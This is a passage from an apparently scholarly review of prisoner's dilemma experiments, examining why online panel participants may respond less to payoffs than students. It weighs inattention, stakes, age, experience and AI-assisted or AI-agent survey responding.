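A simple contrast with the harsher games would not explain this fall. A gain of 13 dollars from mutual cooperation should look attractive next to a gain of 1 dollar, so cooperation in the 0.50 game should have risen. If the harsher games did cause the fall, perhaps participants who saw more varied payoffs examined every game more closely, or those who had defected in a harsh game found it easier to defect again. Participants saw the games in random order, so one could test the second idea by checking whether cooperation in the 0.50 game was lower among people who had already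 played the harsher ones, but Rigotti and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also did not randomly assign people to four or six games, so differences between the recruits could also explain the fall.

### The pool or the measure?

The first Prolific sample's weak response looks surprising if the Rapoport ratio is the right measure of the payoffs, but less so if people care mainly about the gain from mutual cooperation, because EFF, which measures that gain, is lower in the 0.71 game than in the 0.50 game.

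The coefficients that Gächter and colleagues estimated for RISK, TEMPT and EFF give a rough idea of what to expect. RISK changes by −0.639, TEMPT by −0.114 and EFF by −0.093. For the Nottingham students who played eight games, the predicted change in the cooperation rate is

(−0.094 × −0.639) + (−0.408 × −0.114) + (0.245 × −0.093) = 0.060 + 0.046 − 0.023,

or about 8 percentage points. The same calculation gives 9 points for the Mechanical Turk workers who played all eight games, and practically no change for those who played one.

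This calculation is only illustrative, because RISK is 0.11 in the 0.71 game, far below the tested values of 0.55 and 0.90. RISK never had a statistically significant effect, and dropping it lowers the predictions for people who played eight games to 2 points for students and 4 for workers.

The laboratory pilot avoids the problem of range because its games covered nearly all possible values of the three measures. Its coefficients were −0.044 for RISK, −0.083 for TEMPT and 0.399 for EFF. They predict that cooperation would change by 0.05 percentage points between the original dilemmas, with a 95 percent interval of about plus or minus 5 points. Laboratory students who behaved like those in the pilot would therefore have cooperated at almost the same rate in both games, like the first Prolific sample.

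The next table extends the calculation to all four dilemmas. Each figure is a change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.05 to 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted from** | | | | |
| Santa Barbara curve | +12 | +19 | +17 | +48 |
| Nottingham students, 15 games each | +11 | +12 | 0 | +23 |
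| Nottingham students, eight games each | +10 | +10 | +8 | +28 |
| Mechanical Turk, eight games each | +8 | +8 | +9 | +26 |
| Mechanical Turk, one game each | +5 | +5 | −1 | +10 |
| **Observed in the follow-up** | | | | |
| Prolific | +1 | +16 | +10 | +26 |
| CloudResearch | +7 | +8 | +12 | +26 |

The middle step, from 0.25 to 0.50, is the fairest comparison with the eight-game estimates, because RISK stays at 0.75 and TEMPT and EFF lie within the tested range or just outside it. The Nottingham students' coefficients predict a rise of 10 points, and the two panels together showed a rise of 11. But the interval around the 11-point rise runs from about 3 to 19 points, so it does not quite exclude the 19 points that the Santa Barbara curve predicts.

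Over the whole range, the online response lies between the two Nottingham predictions. These predictions assume that each measure has a linear effect, even in the 0.05 game, which fails the efficiency condition that all the Nottingham games met. Still, the follow-up results are consistent with online participants being as responsive as students.

The Pittsburgh students and the first Prolific sample faced the same payoffs in the original pair of games, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain any difference in their responses. If their responses really differed, the difference must come from the people, their pay or the setting. The measure could still matter indirectly, because a pool that cares more about temptation would respond more strongly to this pair than a pool that cares more about mutual gains, even if both were equally responsive overall. The average response to one pair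 of games cannot show whether two pools differ in overall responsiveness or in which payoffs they care about.

### Large collections of two-by-two games

For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment on Prolific that varied payoffs across many kinds of games. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans in December 2023. Each person played 20 different one-shot games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and one game counted for payment, at 1 cent per point.

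The collection contains 1,208 games with two players and two options each, but it provides little evidence on the prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues wanted to cover as many payoff rankings as possible, so they generated only three games for each ranking in which both players have a dominant option, including the prisoner's dilemma. With about 39 decisions per player role, three games provide only around 230 choices. The payoffs also generally differ between the two players, so a single Rapoport ratio may not describe the game for both. The paper does not report separate cooperation rates for prisoner's dilemmas.

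The results are more informative about how Prolific members respond to payoffs in general. A simple model predicted their choices fairly well. It assumes that people dislike risk, expect their opponent to choose at random, and pick the option that is better for themselves, but sometimes err. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 percent and a neural network trained on the data scores 100 percent, this model scored 82 percent. The standard prediction from game theory, in which both players respond perfectly to each other, scored 24 percent.

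Leaving risk aversion aside, the same reasoning suggests another way to order the four dilemmas in the follow-up. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating costs a player an average of

[(T − R) + (P − S)]/2.

This is $9.50 in the 0.05 game, $9.00 in the 0.25 game, $6.50 in the 0.50 game and $2.00 in the 0.71 game. The order is the same as with the Rapoport ratio, but the two harshest games are almost equal. That fits their cooperation rates on Prolific, which were 32 and 33 percent.

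As in Santa Barbara, participants cooperated too often for errors by selfish players to be the whole explanation. In the 0.71 game, 99 of 165 CloudResearch participants cooperated (p = 0.01 against a rate of one half), as did 73 of 125 on Prolific (p = 0.07). The average cost may still help explain why a large change in the ratio sometimes has little effect.

Zhu and colleagues also found that participants' choices followed differences in expected payoffs less closely in more complex games. Games were made complex by features such as the number of reasoning steps, difficult trade-offs between the options, and inequality between the players' payoffs. A second experiment in April 2024, with 500 new games and 1,008 participants, confirmed the pattern. People also took longer and felt less certain in the more complex games. Prolific participants may therefore respond weakly to payoffs in one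 pair of dilemmas but more strongly in other games.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compares language models with people, using Zhu and colleagues' data and a newer collection by Moore and colleagues. The newer collection has 64,944 human choices from 451 sessions, each covering all 144 combinations of the two players' payoff rankings. But every game uses payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the collection includes only one prisoner's dilemma, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 and a Rapoport ratio of one third. It can therefore be used to measure how often people cooperate in that game, but not how cooperation changes when the amounts change and their ranking stays the same.

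## Possible reasons for a weaker response online

Online participants may respond less to payoffs than students do, but this is not certain. The clearest sign of a difference comes from the first Prolific sample, where cooperation rose by only 1 percentage point between the two original dilemmas, compared with 12 points among students in Pittsburgh. Prolific members also cooperated unusually often in the low-ratio game, where defecting pays well. A good explanation should account for both facts, and for the 7-point rise in the CloudResearch panel, which played the same games under the same payment rule.

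### Inattention

People who choose at random move a pool's cooperation rates towards one half and reduce its response to payoffs in proportion to their share of the pool. People who always take the first option reduce the response by the same proportion. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that 17.5 percent of Prolific members were inattentive. The Santa Barbara curve predicts a difference of 17.2 points for attentive people, so the expected difference on Prolific is 0.825 × 17.2, or 14.2 points. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, assuming that all inattentive people choose at random.

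| Inattentive share | Low-ratio dilemma | High-ratio dilemma | Payoff response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 65% | 17 points |
| 17.5% (Prolific estimate) | 48% | 63% | 14 points |
| 55% (Mechanical Turk estimate) | 49% | 57% | 8 points |
| 94% | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Observed in the first Prolific sample | 57% | 58% | 1 point |

For inattention to shrink the response to 1 point, 94 percent of participants would have to be inattentive. Even a response of 6 points, the top of the 95 percent interval, would require 65 percent. Random choice also cannot explain the level of cooperation in the low-ratio game, because mixing rates of 48 and 50 percent cannot produce a rate of 57 percent. After excluding the estimated inattentive share, the remaining Prolific members cooperated at rates of about 58 and 59 percent.

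The shortfall is smaller if the benchmark is the 8-point rise implied by the results for the Nottingham students who played eight games. Inattention of 17.5 percent would reduce that rise to 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval of −1 to 7 for the two Prolific samples combined. But inattention accounts for only 1.4 points of the shortfall in this case, and the choice of benchmark accounts for most of the rest.

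Students may not be more attentive than online participants. According to *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks than undergraduates or Mechanical Turk workers. If attention were the main influence on how strongly people respond to payoffs, the Prolific and CloudResearch participants should have responded at least as strongly as students.

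The no-conflict games might not detect participants who notice the order of the payoffs but ignore their size, because participants can pass by noticing which option pays more. These participants would then make the same choice in every prisoner's dilemma, since the order never changes. But when Rigotti and colleagues used a wider range of payoffs on Prolific, cooperation rose by 26 points, so at least a quarter of the participants must have responded to the amounts.

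### The laboratory setting

People who take part at home may be distracted, which would weaken their response to payoffs, or feel less observed, which might make them cooperate less. Rigotti and colleagues tested the effect of the setting separately by running the same games with students over Zoom. The response was 12.2 points, as in the laboratory. The Zoom students cooperated somewhat more than the laboratory students, contrary to what the researchers expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

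However, each setting had only 74 students, so the interval for the difference between the two responses extends about 17 points either way. The setting could therefore have an effect larger than the gap between students and Prolific participants. The Zoom sessions also followed laboratory procedures closely, so they do not show how students behave when they complete a study alone at a time they choose.

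The Nottingham experiments allow a more precise comparison. Students played in a laboratory in Gächter and colleagues' pilot and online in their first main study. Between two games whose Rapoport ratios differ as much as those of the Pittsburgh dilemmas, the estimated responses imply that cooperation rises by 9 points in the laboratory and 8 online. The interval for the difference runs from about 5 points weaker online to 3 points stronger. The two groups played different games, but there is little sign that playing online greatly weakens students' response.

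### Lower stakes

Online participants in the Pittsburgh study had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving money for one of their choices. In the altruism model, this should not affect cooperation, because dividing every payoff by ten leaves the thresholds for cooperation unchanged. But lower stakes could make people think less carefully, which would have the same effects as inattention.

Low stakes could also weaken the response if people attach a fixed value to doing the right thing. Suppose a player would give up at most $1 to cooperate and thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the game counts for payment, cooperating costs an average of $6.50 in the low-ratio game and $2.00 in the high-ratio game. For students, each game had a one-in-four chance of counting, so the expected costs were $1.63 and $0.50, and this player would cooperate only in the high-ratio game.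 For online participants, the chance was one in forty and the expected costs were $0.16 and $0.05, so the same player would cooperate in both. Low stakes could cause both the high cooperation and the weak response on Prolific.

Experiments that vary the stakes between participants offer little support for this idea. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) randomly assigned 756 Mechanical Turk workers to one of four games, with or without money at stake. All received 40 cents for taking part, and those playing for money could earn up to another dollar. In the dictator game, average giving was 44 percent without stakes and 33 percent with them. Stakes had no significant effect in the trust game or in a four-person public goods game with a Rapoport ratio of 0.50.

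The experiment did not include a prisoner's dilemma, and each game had only one set of payoffs, so it could not measure how stakes affect the payoff response. It did include an ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject a proposed division of money, leaving both players with nothing. Some responders accepted a low offer but rejected a higher one, and this was more common when no money was at stake. Real money therefore seems to make choices more consistent. But this result compares some money with none, and the online participants in the Pittsburgh study did have a chance of receiving real money.

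*The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes* (Raihani, Mace and Lamba, 2013) reports another dictator game on Mechanical Turk, in which Indian participants gave less when the stake was $10. Stakes had very little effect on how much Americans gave, and Rigotti and colleagues recruited from the American population. On the American television show *Friend or Foe*, cooperation did not vary with prizes between $200 and $16,000, but on the British show *Golden Balls*, it fell as prizes rose through the lower half of their range and then levelled off.

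Stakes have a much larger effect when the same person faces several of them. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, had 479 Tokyo residents play prisoner's dilemmas in which each player could keep 300, 800 or 1,500 yen or give it to a partner, who received double. The Rapoport ratio is one third at every stake. When both players chose simultaneously, 85 percent cooperated at 300 yen, and cooperation fell sharply as the stake rose. In a separate game with a single stake of 1,000 yen, 151 residents gave nothing. These residents had cooperated 72 percent of the time at 300 yen, 49 percent at 800 and 25 percent at 1,500 in the games with several stakes.

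The altruism model cannot explain this decline, because its threshold for cooperating is the same at every stake. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people cooperate to feel morally righteous when they can see that it costs them little. Whether the cost looks small seems to depend on the other stakes a person sees. The effect was strong among 162 students who played for 100, 200 and 400 yen, so it did not require large amounts. If participants compare costs within a session, reducing every stake tenfold should not weaken their response. The results also support the idea that people respond more strongly to temptation when they can compare several games, as Gächter and colleagues suggested after the effect of TEMPT disappeared in their one-game study.

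Two comparisons between participant pools are also evidence against stakes as the main explanation. Gächter and colleagues paid students and Mechanical Turk workers similar amounts with the same probability, but the workers cooperated 12 points more. Although Prolific and CloudResearch participants had the same one-in-ten chance of payment, only those on CloudResearch responded clearly to the original pair of games. The best test would be to randomly assign members of one panel to certain or one-in-ten payment and have them all play games with different ratios.

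### Age and other characteristics

Online participants are often older than students, which could explain some of their extra cooperation. In *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, Matsumoto, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) studied 408 non-student Tokyo residents aged 20 to 59. Age correlated with a combined measure of prosocial behaviour (0.28) and with cooperation in two prisoner's dilemmas (0.19 and 0.20). A correlation of 0.20 means that people gave roughly 6 percentage points more of their money for each extra decade of age, judging by the spread of choices that Yamagishi and colleagues report for a game of the same design.

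The first study by Gächter and colleagues suggests an effect of similar size. Among its Mechanical Turk workers, each additional year of age was associated with 0.6 points more cooperation. The workers were on average 11 years older than the students and cooperated 12 points more, so age could account for about 7 of those points. But this estimate is imprecise, and the association was only about 0.1 points per year among the 1,601 workers analysed in the one-game study. In the first study, differences by gender, ethnicity and income were not statistically significant among either the students or the workers.

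Age might also affect the payoff response. Matsumoto and colleagues asked participants how they felt about each possible outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Older people took less satisfaction in exploiting a cooperator and were less likely to believe that manipulating others leads to success. Once the researchers accounted for both attitudes, the relation between age and prosocial behaviour was no longer significant. People who dislike exploiting others may cooperate even when T is high, in which case lowering T cannot make them cooperate more.

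The available data do not support age differences as an explanation for a weak online response. The Mechanical Turk workers who played all eight games responded to TEMPT about as strongly as the younger students did. In the Tokyo experiments, stakes strongly affected both the students and the mostly older residents. Gächter and colleagues used age only to adjust the average level of cooperation, so their regressions do not show whether older people respond less to payoffs.

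Age may also matter through the speed of decisions. Nava, Margoni and colleagues (2023), in *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, used time limits to make 382 people aged 12 to 79, assigned at random, decide either intuitively or after deliberation. Intuitive decisions favoured cooperation only from the age of 20. If adults who hurry through an online study cooperate by default, their choices would raise average cooperation and weaken the payoff response, which is the pattern found on Prolific. Random choice, by contrast, cannot raise cooperation above one half. Nobody has tested whether hurried, intuitive cooperation explains the Prolific result.

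### Experience with similar studies

Members of online panels may have played many economic games. If they have learned that defecting pays more, they should cooperate less than newcomers. Changes in payoffs could affect their choices less if they choose out of habit, or more if they understand payoff tables better.

Experience seems to lower cooperation within a session. In the first study by Gächter and colleagues, cooperation fell by 2.3 points with each additional game among students and by 1.4 points among workers, even though nobody saw any results. These declines total about 16 and 10 points from the first game to the eighth. In the 2014 transfer experiment by Capraro and colleagues, workers with more experience of economic games also gave less.

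However, experience in earlier studies had no clear effect on cooperation. Gächter and colleagues asked participants whether they had taken part in other experiments more than twice. Students who had done so cooperated 7 points less than other students. Experienced workers cooperated more than other workers, by 1 point among those who played eight games and 4 points among those who played one. None of these differences was statistically significant. More of the students were experienced (49 percent, compared with 38 percent of the workers), so online participants are not always the more experienced group.

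If people mainly learn to defect with experience, experience cannot explain why online participants cooperate more. These analyses measured only how experience affects average cooperation, so it is still unknown whether experience weakens online participants' response to payoffs.

### Answers written by AI

Participants' use of AI cannot explain the weak response on Prolific, because Rigotti and colleagues had reported both Prolific samples by July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT became public. AI could affect newer experiments if participants ask a chatbot for help or have an AI agent complete the study. The effects on average cooperation and on the response to payoffs would depend on what the models chose, so neither can be predicted in general.

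*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues, is the largest measurement of AI agents. The preregistered study had 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check of each respondent's computing environment flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effects of agents or of people using AI for help.

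In a test before the study, the check identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so the few surveys flagged outside Mechanical Turk might also have been completed by people. The check might also miss agents unlike the five in the test.

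Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the check. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a separate study with its own detection tests, found wide variation among seven platforms.

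Participants who use AI for help may be much more common than AI agents. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of their answers were clearly written by a language model, but people also copy text for other reasons, so 45 percent is not an estimate of AI use. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use at nearly one third in text-heavy online work. Neither figure applies directly to a choice between two options.

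Signs of AI in behavioural data can also mislead. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that response-time patterns pointed to bots in one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov showed that these patterns were not sufficient evidence, and the group accepted the criticism in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. They also showed that bots built only by prompting a language model could complete three typical behavioural tasks.

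Platforms have responded with checks on accounts and answers. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes identity and phone checks for new members, and repeated video checks to confirm that a real person is using the account. Members who fail the video checks face immediate suspension. Researchers can also add authenticity checks to their studies to flag AI-generated answers. Prolific reports that in its own tests, 98.7 percent of the flagged answers were AI-generated. That figure does not show how many AI-generated answers the checks miss.

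None of these measurements comes from an economic game, so it is unknown how much AI use changes cooperation or the payoff response in online experiments.
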